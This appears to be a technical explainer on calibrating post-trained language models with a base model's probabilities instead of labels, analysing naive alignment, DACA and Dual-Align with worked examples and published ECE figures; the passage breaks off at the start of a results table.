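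Luo and colleagues also apply the proposition to disagreement questions in general, but it doesn't cover all of them. A base model can prefer a different answer and still give the post-trained model's answer a probability above 1/k. For instance, with logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the base model narrowly prefers B. The best temperature is about 5.1, which is twice as high as for the agreement question but still finite.

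Given the correction, many disagreement questions still raise a pool's best temperature, because the base model puts most of its probability on an option with a lower logit, but some lower it. If the rest of the pool has a best temperature of 2.5, adding the question in the first row of the table pulls the temperature down slightly, towards 2. Luo, Lin and colleagues found disagreement questions on both sides of the boundary in all three of their datasets.

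An infinite temperature is unlikely for a whole pool, because the condition applies to the average and agreement questions can outweigh many disagreement questions. Suppose every question has logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the agreement questions have the reference used earlier, and the disagreement questions have a reference of 0.05, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.10. Each disagreement question alone has an infinite best temperature, but such questions would have to make up more than 85% of the pool before the shared temperature became infinite. A team is more likely to get a finite temperature that looks reasonable but is too high.

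### Whose accuracy the reference's confidence describes

A second problem would remain even if a temperature could match the reference perfectly. If the assistant answers A and a well-calibrated base model answers B with a confidence of 0.70, the team needs to know how often A is correct, and the 0.70 gives little information about that.

Luo and colleagues formalise this in Proposition 3.2. They treat the unlabelled pool as a mixture in which a share π of the questions are disagreement questions. They then suppose that the base model is perfectly calibrated and that the post-trained model has taken over its confidence exactly. On agreement questions the two models give the same answers, so they have the same accuracy. On disagreement questions they don't. The post-trained model's average confidence therefore equals the base model's accuracy and misses its own by

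gap = π × (post-trained accuracy − base accuracy, both on disagreement questions)

Suppose the models disagree on 30% of the questions, and on those the base model is right 35% of the time and the post-trained model 50%. The gap is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points. A perfect match usually leaves the post-trained model underconfident, because post-training usually improves accuracy. It would leave the model overconfident in a field where post-training had reduced accuracy.

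The printed formula multiplies π by the difference in accuracy over the whole unlabelled pool, not just over the disagreement questions. That difference already includes a factor of π, because it averages in the agreement questions, where the difference is zero. The formula therefore seems to count the disagreement rate twice. In the example, it would give 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 points instead of 4.5. This is probably a notation error, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

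The proposition also calls the gap an ECE, but the proof in the appendix averages confidence minus correctness without taking absolute values. It therefore establishes a gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The ECE is at least as large as this gap.

So the size of this error depends on both how much accuracy post-training added and how often the models disagree. If the models disagreed on half of the questions but were right equally often on that half, the averages would still match.

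### A pool of ten questions

A constructed pool of ten questions shows how the two problems combine. Each question stands for a hundred others like it, so that the accuracies are meaningful. The post-trained model has logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0 on all ten, so it always answers A with 97% confidence.

| | Seven agreement questions | Three disagreement questions | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probabilities | 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 | – |
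| Base model's answer | A | B | – |
| Base model's confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Base model's accuracy | 85% | 35% | 70% |
| Post-trained model's accuracy | 85% | 50% | 74.5% |

The base model is perfectly calibrated on this pool by the usual definition, because its confidence is always 70% and 70% of its answers are correct. The share of disagreements is not unusual either. Luo, Lin and colleagues found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on MedMCQA between a range of post-trained models and their base models.

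The mean logit under the reference is 4.60 on an agreement question, as before. On a disagreement question it is

0.15 × 6 + 0.70 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.40

This is just above the plain mean of 2.25, so the three disagreement questions have a finite best temperature of their own. But it is about 35, at which the confidence in A is only 28%. (Proposition 3.3 would make it infinite, since the reference gives A only 0.15. Here the mistake hardly matters.)

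The target logit averages 0.7 × 4.60 + 0.3 × 2.40 = 3.94 over the ten questions, and the rescaled model reaches this mean at a temperature of about 3.5. Its logit is then 0.66 below the target on each of the seven agreement questions and 1.54 above it on each of the three disagreement questions. These differences cancel because 7 × 0.66 = 3 × 1.54. The model's confidence is 57%, although 74.5% of its answers are correct.

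Four temperatures put this result in perspective:

| Temperature | What it achieves | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No correction | 97.3% | +22.8 points |
| 2.24 | Average confidence equals accuracy | 74.5% | 0 |
| 2.50 | Same confidence as the base model | 70.0% | −4.5 points |
| 3.53 | Naive alignment | 57.2% | −17.3 points |

Naive alignment turns a model that is 23 points overconfident into one that is 17 points underconfident. All ten questions have the same confidence, so ECE is just the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it would show a modest improvement from 22.8% to 17.3% despite the change of direction.

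Of the 17.3 points, 4.5 come from the difference in accuracy and would remain even if the post-trained model had exactly the base model's confidence on every question. The other 12.8 points are the drop from 70% to 57.2%, which happens because KL divergence compares the models' probabilities for each option, rather than their confidence in their top answers. On a disagreement question, the post-trained model would have to put 15% on A and 70% on B to match the base model. No temperature can do that because A always keeps the largest probability, so the closest match is a nearly flat distribution.

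The three disagreement questions also account for about 70% of the loss at T = 1, where the divergence is 2.71 on each of them and 0.51 on each agreement question.

Using one temperature for both kinds of question doesn't cause the overshoot. A single temperature of 2.50 would match the base model's average confidence over all ten questions, but minimizing KL divergence gives a different temperature. Fitting the two kinds separately wouldn't help the average either, because temperatures of 2.47 and 35 would give an average confidence of about 58%.

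The shared temperature makes confidence less accurate on the agreement questions, where the reference was useful. A temperature fitted to these questions alone would give them a confidence of 70%. The shared fit gives them 57%, although 85% of the answers are correct. The disagreement questions, which caused the problem, remain 7 points overconfident. If the hospital group acted on answers with a confidence above 65% and sent the rest to a doctor, naive alignment would send every answer to the doctor, including the large group of mostly correct answers to the agreement questions.

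The pool is simpler than real data. A post-trained model is probably less confident, on average, when it disagrees with its base model, so its logits are closer together and these questions affect the temperature less than the three in the example. But disagreement can be more common than 30%. On MathQA, a set of maths word problems, the median disagreement rate was 46.7%. A pool with the same two kinds of question and that rate of disagreement would have a naive temperature of about 4.5 and a confidence of 50%.

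### Evidence from real models

Luo and colleagues demonstrated the overshoot on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, using questions from two MMLU subjects, computer security and college chemistry. After naive alignment, the model's reliability diagram showed clear underconfidence. They then fitted the temperature separately on the agreement questions, on the disagreement questions and on both together, and plotted how it changed during each fit. On disagreement questions alone, the temperature rose steadily to a very high value. The fit on all questions ended at a higher temperature than the fit on agreement questions alone, as the ten-question pool would lead one to expect.

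This model didn't need such a high temperature. Averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects, its ECE was 22.0% before correction, and temperature scaling with labels, using one temperature per subject, reduced it to 8.6%. Since one temperature per subject can remove most of the error, the overshoot comes from the target that naive alignment fits the temperature to.

The height of the curve for disagreement questions is less informative than its direction. Luo and colleagues fitted their temperatures with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.05 and 400 passes through the data. One step of Adam is rarely much larger than the learning rate, so if a subject's questions fit into one batch and the optimiser adjusts the temperature directly, the temperature can rise by only about 20 in the whole run, wherever the optimum is. The curve would climb whether the optimum were infinite or, say, 35.

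A team can avoid this uncertainty by comparing the mean logit under the reference with the plain mean, instead of running a general-purpose optimiser. If the mean under the reference is higher, the team can use bisection to find the best b, which is where the slope changes sign. Otherwise, no finite temperature is best, and the value at which an optimiser stops is meaningless.

Luo and colleagues also show the same underconfidence in reliability diagrams for several other models on MMLU, which adds to what would otherwise be weak evidence from one model and two subjects with little data. The derivation also explains why underconfidence should be common. Luo, Wang and colleagues call naive alignment on disagreement questions "counterproductive" too, but they cite the DACA results for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

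Luo, Lin and colleagues tested more models. They started from a fit on agreement questions only, then gradually put the disagreement questions back at full weight until the procedure was the same as naive alignment. On both MedMCQA and MathQA, the average ECE was lowest when they had put back roughly half of the disagreement questions, and rose as they added the rest. This is further evidence against naive alignment, but it also suggests that some disagreement questions are useful for the fit.

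Naive alignment won't always leave a model underconfident. The derivation assumes a well-calibrated reference, but some base models are overconfident, as Tan and colleagues found on Natural Questions. An overconfident reference makes the fitted temperature too low, while disagreement questions usually make it too high, and the two errors can cancel. In the ten-question pool, naive alignment would look perfect if the post-trained model were right 57% of the time. A team that got a good result this way would have no reason to expect it again on the next set of questions, because the models might disagree more or less often there.

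## Fitting only on questions where the two models agree

Questions where the two models disagree cause the overshoot. DACA, Luo and colleagues' method, avoids it by fitting the temperature only on questions where the models agree, so the base model's confidence and the post-trained model's accuracy concern the same answer. This removes much of the calibration error on most models. Its main weakness is that these questions are easier than the rest, so a base model that is well calibrated overall tends to be underconfident on them.

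The filter is the new part of DACA. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) had already proposed choosing an assistant's temperature by minimising the KL divergence from its base model's probabilities, which is the same loss as in naive alignment and uses no labels. The 2023 paper recommends this to teams with only a few example questions, because a model's accuracy on a few questions can be far from its accuracy in general. Luo and colleagues nonetheless describe DACA as the first approach to use unlabelled data for calibrating a language model after training.

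### The procedure

DACA gives each question an indicator a, which is 1 if the two models choose the same option and 0 if they don't. The loss is

loss(T) = average over all questions of a × KL(p‖q)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities, as in naive alignment. The other steps are the same too. The team runs both models on the unlabelled questions, compares their answers to set a, and finds the T with the lowest loss. Luo and colleagues use the Adam settings described earlier, with batches of 256 questions.

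The team doesn't run the base model in deployment, so it can't tell which future questions the two models would disagree on, and it applies the same temperature to all of them.

On MedMCQA and MathQA, Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature on a random 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest, using five random splits. On MMLU, they fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects on that subject's validation set, then averaged the results over subjects and five prompts.

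They also applied the filter to two more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each option's logit its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset. With four options, vector scaling has 8 parameters and matrix scaling has 20. Unlike a temperature, both can change the chosen answer. If A has a logit of 2.0 and B has 1.9, a multiplier of 0.9 for A and 1 for B, with no offsets, lowers A to 1.8 and changes the answer to B.

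The extra parameters in vector and matrix scaling did not improve calibration on MedMCQA. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had an ECE of 3.8% after vector scaling and 3.7% after matrix scaling, compared with 3.5% after scaling with a single temperature. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the figures were 4.1%, 4.4% and 3.9%, respectively. Based on these results, a team that wants to keep the assistant's answers has no reason to use anything other than a single temperature.

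### Results on MMLU

The table shows the ECE for the four models in the main MMLU comparison. CAPE, another method that doesn't use labels, averages a model's predictions over several versions of the prompt, with the options in different orders, so it needs extra runs for every question in deployment.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
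| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7% | 13.9% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 11.5% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2% | 10.3% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

DACA beats labelled scaling on three of these four models, which is surprising because it never uses a correct answer. However, it does so on only four of the eleven models for which Luo and colleagues report MMLU figures. On average, DACA reduces ECE from 20.0% to 8.9% and labelled scaling reduces it to 8.7%, so the two are about equal.

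Labelled scaling does no better than this largely because it has so few labels. MMLU's validation sets contain about 1,500 questions, an average of 27 per subject, and some subjects have only about ten. If a model is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on 27 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a temperature fitted to those labels can easily leave the model's confidence off by a similar amount. With ten labels the fit can fail completely. A model that is right 90% of the time will answer all ten correctly about 35% of the time, and the best-fitting temperature is then zero.

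The base model's probabilities are less noisy than labels because a label only marks an answer right or wrong, while a probability of 0.7 averages over both outcomes. Suppose the models agree on 19 of the 27 questions, and the base model's confidence on those 19 has a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average confidence then has a standard error of about 5 points, roughly half that of the accuracy computed from labels.

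However, the base model's confidence may also be systematically too high or too low, and adding more questions doesn't reduce that error. In labelled scaling, the error in the measured accuracy shrinks as labels are added, with a standard error of 0.7 points at 4,200 labels. Labelled scaling should therefore outperform fitting to the base model's confidence as the labelled set grows, unless the base model is very well calibrated.

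### Results with more labels

On MedMCQA, where labelled scaling could use 30% of the questions, DACA still roughly matched it on the three models with comparable figures. The ECE of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct fell from 21.8% to 3.9% with DACA and 4.1% with labelled scaling. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct it fell from 19.8% to 3.5% and 3.6%, and for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat from 26.6% to 1.7% and 1.8%. The differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between random splits. For the DeepSeek model, though, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst confidence bin was 33.5 points with DACA and 11.5 points with labelled scaling.

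DACA also worked after each stage of the Tulu models' post-training. It reduced ECE on MedMCQA to 4.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 5.4% after DPO and 6.0% after reinforcement learning, a range of less than 1.5 points compared with ten points before correction. Similarly, it reduced the ECE of three models trained from Llama-3-8B by other methods from between 16% and 23% to about 7% for all three. When the reference is the same base model, the remaining error seems to depend little on how overconfident post-training had made the assistant.

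Results on MathQA vary more:

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.8% | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

On the 14B model, DACA has a clearly lower ECE than labelled scaling, but labelled scaling has the better Brier score, 0.213 against 0.220. On the 32B model, labelled scaling again has a higher ECE and a slightly better Brier score. Labelled scaling minimises log loss, so it doesn't necessarily give the lowest ECE.

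DACA works less well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It removes only about half of the model's calibration error, while a single temperature fitted with labels removes 80%. Luo, Lin and colleagues got almost the same ECE, 7.4%, when they ran DACA on this model, so the result probably isn't specific to one setup. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures don't show whether DACA's temperature was too high or too low.

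### Results from later papers

Two later papers, which introduce Dual-Align and SupportCal, use DACA as a baseline. Three of DACA's four authors also worked on Dual-Align, while SupportCal comes from a separate group. Both teams had some incentive to show DACA's weaknesses, but their tests cover more models and, in one case, far more labels.

For Dual-Align, Luo, Wang and colleagues pooled the test questions from all MMLU subjects and used 30% of them, about 4,200, to fit the temperature. They did the same with MedMCQA:

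| Benchmark | Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 23.8% | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| MedMCQA | Gemma-3-27B | 37.1% | 26.9% | 6.9% |

Labelled scaling has the lowest error in every row, which supports the explanation that small labelled sets hurt its results in the original MMLU test. Errors on the pooled questions aren't directly comparable with averages over 57 small subjects, but the methods can be compared fairly within each row. ECE also varied with the prompt's wording. Across four different instructions for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it ranged from 5.1% to 7.8% for DACA and from 1.4% to 1.9% for labelled scaling.

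The same paper also tested a version of DACA that used only the KL loss, without the agreement filter. This version is close to naive alignment, and it left Llama-3.1-8B with an ECE of 10.3% on MMLU, hardly better than no correction. DACA's 7.8% is a real improvement over fitting on every question, but it is still far above the 1.5% achieved with labels.

Luo, Lin and colleagues found that DACA reduced average ECE from 31.9% to 6.7% across twelve models on MedMCQA, and from 26.4% to 7.8% across seven models on MathQA. Some models remained poorly calibrated after correction. Yi-1.5-9B had an ECE of 19.8% on MathQA, though only 2.7% on MedMCQA, and two other Yi models had ECEs of about 13% and 14% on MedMCQA. CAPE did slightly better than DACA on MathQA, with an average ECE of 7.5% and a lower ECE on four of the seven models.

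For Gemma-3-27B on MedMCQA, Luo, Wang and colleagues report an ECE of 26.9% after DACA, while Luo, Lin and colleagues report 3.9%. Their ECEs before correction also differ, at 37.1% and 30.1%, so the groups probably used different prompts or read different answer tokens. A poor prompt could make the base model overconfident and explain the larger error, but neither group's results show whether this happened. A team can't assume that a good published result for its model will hold in its own setup.

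### Whether the reference is calibrated on agreement questions

Luo and colleagues say that the filter lets alignment happen "only when the PLM's scores serve as a trustworthy proxy for correctness". The filter does help, because the two models have the same accuracy on questions where they agree. But the base model's confidence is a good proxy for that accuracy only if the base model is calibrated on those questions in particular, which good calibration across all questions doesn't guarantee.

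When two models choose different answers, at most one of them can be right. If the post-trained model is at least as accurate as the base model on disagreement questions, the base model can be right on no more than half of them. A base model with an average confidence above 50% on these questions is therefore overconfident there. If its average confidence over all questions equals its accuracy, it must be underconfident on the agreement questions to make up for this:

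underconfidence on agreement questions = [π / (1 − π)] × overconfidence on disagreement questions

As before, π is the share of disagreement questions. In the ten-question pool from the previous section, the base model is 70% confident on every question, but its accuracy on the disagreement questions is 35%. It is 35 points overconfident there, so it is 3/7 × 35 = 15 points underconfident on the agreement questions, where its accuracy is 85%.

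The multiplier grows quickly with the disagreement rate, from 0.41 at the MedMCQA median of 28.9% to 0.88 at the MathQA median of 46.7%. If the reference were equally overconfident on disagreement questions in both tests, it would be about twice as underconfident on agreement questions in MathQA as in MedMCQA.

A real base model is probably less confident when its post-trained version disagrees with it, which makes the effect smaller. If its confidence is 76% on the agreement questions and 56% on the others, again with an average of 70%, it is 9 points underconfident on the agreement questions instead of 15. The effect disappears only if disagreement carries no information about correctness beyond what the base model's confidence provides.

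The hospital group can check part of this without labels by averaging the base model's confidence on the disagreement questions. If the average is well above 50%, and post-training hasn't made the assistant less accurate in this field, the base model is overconfident on those questions. To infer that the base model is underconfident on the agreement questions, the group also has to assume that the model is calibrated overall, which the group can't check without labels.

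### When both models are wrong

Language models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, and found that when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The rate was about two points higher for models from the same company, and it rose with the models' accuracy. If the mistakes were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

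The ten-question pool fits this fairly well. Both models are wrong on 15% of its questions. They give the same wrong answer on 10.5% of the questions and different wrong answers on 4.5%, so they agree on 70% of the questions they both get wrong. A rate somewhat above 60% is plausible for a base model and its post-trained version, since both learned from the same pre-training data.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from competing companies on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, about twice as many as expected under the test's random baseline. The models were also confident in the errors they shared, and four models all got the same six questions wrong. The sample is small, and one of the comparisons with other Claude models wasn't statistically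 significant, but the results suggest that even models from different companies can share confident mistakes.

Mistakes that both models make counteract the selection effect, because they lower accuracy on agreement questions. In a field with many common misconceptions, the base model could even be overconfident on those questions, and DACA would then fit a temperature that is too low. The error would not show up in the unlabelled data, because without labels DACA cannot distinguish a medical myth that both models learned in pre-training from a fact that both learned.

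### The ten questions again

In the ten-question pool, DACA drops the three disagreement questions and fits the other seven. The best temperature is 2.47, which gives a confidence of 70.5% on all ten, because the post-trained model has the same logits on every question. The table compares this with other temperatures. Positive numbers mean overconfidence, in percentage points:

| Fit | Temperature | Confidence | All ten (74.5% correct) | Seven agreement questions (85% correct) | Three disagreement questions (50% correct) |
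|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 97.3% | +22.8 | +12.3 | +47.3 |
| Naive alignment | 3.53 | 57.2% | −17.3 | −27.8 | +7.2 |
| Agreement questions only | 2.47 | 70.5% | −4.0 | −14.5 | +20.5 |
| Average confidence equals accuracy | 2.24 | 74.5% | 0 | −10.5 | +24.5 |

Leaving out the disagreement questions cuts the overall error from 17.3 points to 4.0. The filter removes the excess flattening, which came from trying to match answers the post-trained model doesn't prefer. A gap remains because the two models differ in accuracy. The post-trained model ends up with roughly the base model's confidence of 70% but is right 74.5% of the time.

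The overall error of 4 points is also much smaller than the error on either kind of question. The model is 14.5 points underconfident where the two models agree and 20.5 points overconfident where they don't, but ECE doesn't show this because every answer has the same confidence. If the hospital group acts only on answers with a confidence above 65%, it will now act on all ten, including the three on which the assistant is right only half the time, whereas after naive alignment it would have sent all ten to a doctor.

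The last row shows that labels wouldn't solve this problem with a single temperature, because the agreement questions need a temperature of about 1.7 and the disagreement questions about 4.5. On real data, the post-trained model is probably less confident when it disagrees with its base model, so its scaled confidence can differ somewhat between the two kinds of question even with one temperature.

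DACA can also leave the post-trained model overconfident overall. With the base model whose confidence on agreement questions is 76%, DACA would give the post-trained model a confidence of about 76%, which is 1.5 points above its overall accuracy. This happens even though the base model is still underconfident on the questions used for the fit.

Results from real models suggest that DACA often leaves some overconfidence. Average ECE fell when Luo, Lin and colleagues put about half of the disagreement questions back into the fit. Adding disagreement questions usually raises the temperature, so the agreement-only temperature was probably too low for many of their models. The selection effect may still make the reference underconfident on agreement questions, but the post-trained model's overconfidence on disagreement questions may outweigh it, as in the example with 76%. Shared errors or a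 generally overconfident base model could also leave the post-trained model overconfident.

### Other costs of the filter

DACA discards every question on which the two models disagree. At the median rates, that is more than a quarter of MedMCQA and almost half of MathQA. Luo, Wang and colleagues criticise the method as data-inefficient. This is a minor problem for a team with thousands of unlabelled questions. Losing 46.7% of the questions raises the random error of an average by about 37%, which the team can offset by collecting nearly twice as many. The loss matters more with small samples, such as an MMLU subject with ten questions, and probably also when the reference comes from another model family, as in the GPT-4o test, because unrelated models are likely to disagree more often.

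However many questions the team collects, it fits the temperature only on those where the two models agree, then applies it to the rest as well. The questions where they disagree are often the ones on which post-training changed what the model knows or how it uses that knowledge, so the agreement questions may not show how overconfident the model is on them. The team could send every disagreement to a doctor, but it would then have to run both models on each question in deployment.

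Luo and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. Running the base model requires a modest amount of extra computation, and the filter leaves fewer questions for the fit. They consider the second acceptable because unlabelled data is usually plentiful, and they suggest that later work could find a use for the questions where the models disagree.

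## When the two models reach their answers by different processes

DACA compares only the two models' final outputs. In January 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues argued that this misses part of the problem, because post-training changes how a model arrives at an answer as well as its confidence in that answer. Their method, Dual-Align (renamed DiCal in a later revision of the paper), also compares the models' middle layers. It had a lower ECE than DACA in every comparison they tabulate, but there is much less evidence that it works for the reason they give.

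### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds a value to each number. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

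The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies the hidden state of a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, a step the model normally takes only after its last layer. The result shows which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. Luo, Wang and colleagues do this at every layer for the last token of the prompt. They keep the logits of the four answer letters and apply the softmax to them, which gives one set of option probabilities per layer for each question.

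Their printed formula leaves out the model's final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state. The usual version, given in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), applies it first, so the readout at the last layer equals the model's real output. The omission may only be shorthand, but a team that implements Dual-Align should include the normalisation, because part of the method depends on the size of the logits.

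To compare two models at a layer, Luo, Wang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the same in both directions, and with base-2 logarithms it always lies between 0 and 1. In the ten-question pool from the earlier sections, the post-trained model is always 97% confident in A. The JSD between the two models' final outputs is 0.11 on an agreement question, where the base model gives A 70%, and 0.60 on a disagreement question, where it gives B 70%.

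### Confidence drift and process drift

Luo, Wang and colleagues computed this divergence at every layer for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version on MMLU. It stayed small in all layers on questions where the two models agreed, but where they disagreed it was negligible in the early layers and then jumped at a middle layer.

They conclude that post-training causes two kinds of calibration error:

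- **Confidence drift** occurs on agreement questions. The two models' intermediate predictions stay similar, but the post-trained model's final confidence is inflated.
- **Process drift** occurs on disagreement questions. The intermediate predictions split at some layer, and the models end up with different answers.

In their view, DACA corrects confidence drift but not process drift. They argue that matching final confidences on questions where the two models disagree would be counterproductive, because it would force the post-trained model to match "a conclusion produced by a fundamentally different inference process". They propose instead to correct the process after the point where the models diverge.

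Part of the finding follows from how they sorted the questions. Disagreement questions are those on which the two models' final answers differ, so their final distributions usually differ a lot too, and if the divergence starts near zero, it has to rise somewhere. The finding adds that the rise is sudden and happens in the middle of the network.

The two models may process the question in the same way until the layer where the sudden rise occurs, and then diverge. Or they may differ earlier in a form that the logit lens can't detect, and the rise may only mark the layer where answers become readable. *A Layer-wise Study* gives some support to the second explanation, because it found that the top token in the middle layers of its models was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. Dual-Align's readout can't show this, because it rescales the probabilities of the four letters to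 sum to one, however small they are.

### Two separate claims

The argument against matching final confidences combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that when the two models disagree on a question, the base model's confidence is in a different answer. This is true however the models reach their answers, and it is enough to explain why naive alignment overshoots.

The other claim is that the models' internal processes matter in themselves. If so, differences between those processes should help predict calibration error even among questions with the same final outputs. When the models agree on an answer, the base model's confidence should be less reliable if their middle layers diverged first. When they disagree, matching that confidence should do less harm if the models stayed close until the last few layers and then chose different options by a small margin.

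MMLU has an answer key, so Luo, Wang and colleagues could have tested both predictions by sorting the questions within each group by the size of the jump. They don't report such a test. Instead, they compare all the agreement questions with all the disagreement questions. These groups differ in their final answers as well as in their middle layers, so the comparison can't separate the two claims.

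### How Dual-Align fits the temperature

Dual-Align uses all the unlabelled questions, without DACA's agreement filter. For each question it does the following:

1. Run both models and compute the JSD between their option probabilities at every layer.
2. Find the layer at which the JSD rises most from the layer before. This is the peak divergence layer.
3. From that layer to the last, measure how each model's support for its own answer is spread over the layers, using a quantity called inferential stability entropy (ISE).
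4. Combine two losses, one for the final probabilities and one for the difference in ISE, with a weight that depends on the size of the jump.

It then finds the single temperature that gives the lowest average loss over all questions, and the team uses that temperature in deployment, as with DACA.

Here is an invented example with seven layers, using a disagreement question from the ten-question pool:

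| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD between the models | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Rise from the layer before | – | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Post-trained model's logit for A | – | – | – | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Base model's logit for B | – | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The peak divergence layer is layer 4. To compute ISE, Dual-Align takes the logits of the model's answer from that layer onwards and applies a softmax across layers, where the usual softmax runs across options. For the post-trained model, the logits 0, 2, 4 and 6 become weights of 0.002, 0.016, 0.117 and 0.865. ISE is the entropy of these weights:

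ISE = −[sum over layers of weight × log(weight)]

This gives an ISE of 0.46 for the post-trained model. The base model's logits rise more slowly, so its weights are more even and its ISE is 0.95. If the logit were the same in all four layers, the weights would be equal and the ISE would be log 4 ≈ 1.39.

The process loss is the squared difference between the two values, after dividing the post-trained model's logits by the temperature T:

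process loss = [ISE of post-trained model at T − ISE of base model]²

At T = 1 the loss is (0.46 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.24. At T = 2 the post-trained model's logits become 0, 1, 2 and 3, rising by one per layer like the base model's, so the two entropies are equal and the loss is zero.

The full loss for the question is

(1 − w) × KL(p‖q) + w × process loss

where the KL term is the one from naive alignment and w is the rise in JSD at the peak divergence layer, 0.40 here. Questions on which the models stay close have a small w, so the KL term counts almost fully. A large jump shifts weight to the process loss. There is no weighting parameter for the team to tune.

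Dual-Align needs the hidden states of both models at every layer, so a team can't use it on a model available only through an API. DACA worked on GPT-4o with a base model from another family, but Dual-Align compares each layer with the same-numbered layer in the other model, which makes little sense if the models have different numbers of layers.

### What the entropy term measures

A low ISE means that the support for the answer is concentrated in very few layers, typically because it rises steeply towards the end. Luo, Wang and colleagues instead interpret it as a sign of rigidity, writing that such a model settles on an answer early and then keeps a uniformly high confidence. But under the formula, a model that settled early and held its answer at a constant logit would have the highest possible ISE.

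The paper's evidence for rigidity is a comparison of Qwen2.5-14B with its post-trained version on MMLU. The base model's ISE values form a roughly bell-shaped distribution and have little relation to its confidence. Many of the post-trained model's answers combine a confidence near 100% with an ISE near zero. But scaling up the logits would produce the same pattern. Suppose post-training doubled every logit and changed nothing else. If the final logits had been 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the model's confidence would rise from 79% to 97%. If its answer's logits had been 0, 1, 2 and 3 over the last four layers, its ISE would fall from 0.95 to 0.46. Every layer would still rank the options in the same order, so this would be confidence drift by the paper's definition.

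ISE also has no direct connection to correctness. It depends on the logit of the chosen answer, not on those of the other options. With final logits of 8, 2, 1 and 0, the model's confidence is above 99%, and with 8, 7.9, 0 and 0, it is 52%, but the ISE can be the same in both cases. So a temperature that equalizes two models' entropies across layers may not bring confidence close to accuracy.

When the post-trained model answers A and the base model answers B, the process loss has the same weakness as the KL term it partly replaces. The post-trained model's ISE describes its support for A, but the base model's ISE describes support for B, so Dual-Align is still calibrating the post-trained model using a number that concerns a different answer.

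As the temperature rises, the post-trained model's ISE rises steadily towards its maximum. The base model's ISE is below that maximum unless its logits are exactly equal in every layer, so beyond some finite temperature the process loss only gets worse, both for each question and for the average. This means the process loss practically never favours an infinite temperature, whereas the KL term can on a disagreement question. The process loss could therefore reduce the overshoot simply by pulling the temperature back to a moderate value, even if ISE measured nothing about how the model reasons.

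The weight w doesn't put the two losses on a common scale, so the influence of the process loss also depends on its size relative to the KL term. In the seven-layer example, the KL term is 2.71 at T = 1 and the process loss is 0.24. The KL term alone is lowest at a temperature of about 35, and the process loss alone at 2. With w = 0.40, the combined loss is lowest at about 17, so the KL term still dominates on a question where it is supposed to do harm. The process loss must have more influence than this in real models, since adding it changes the results a lot.

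### Results

The table adds two methods, Dual-Align and internal consistency, to the MMLU results from the previous section. Both use middle layers. Internal consistency measures confidence as the share of layers whose prediction matches the final answer.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | Internal consistency | DACA | Dual-Align | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
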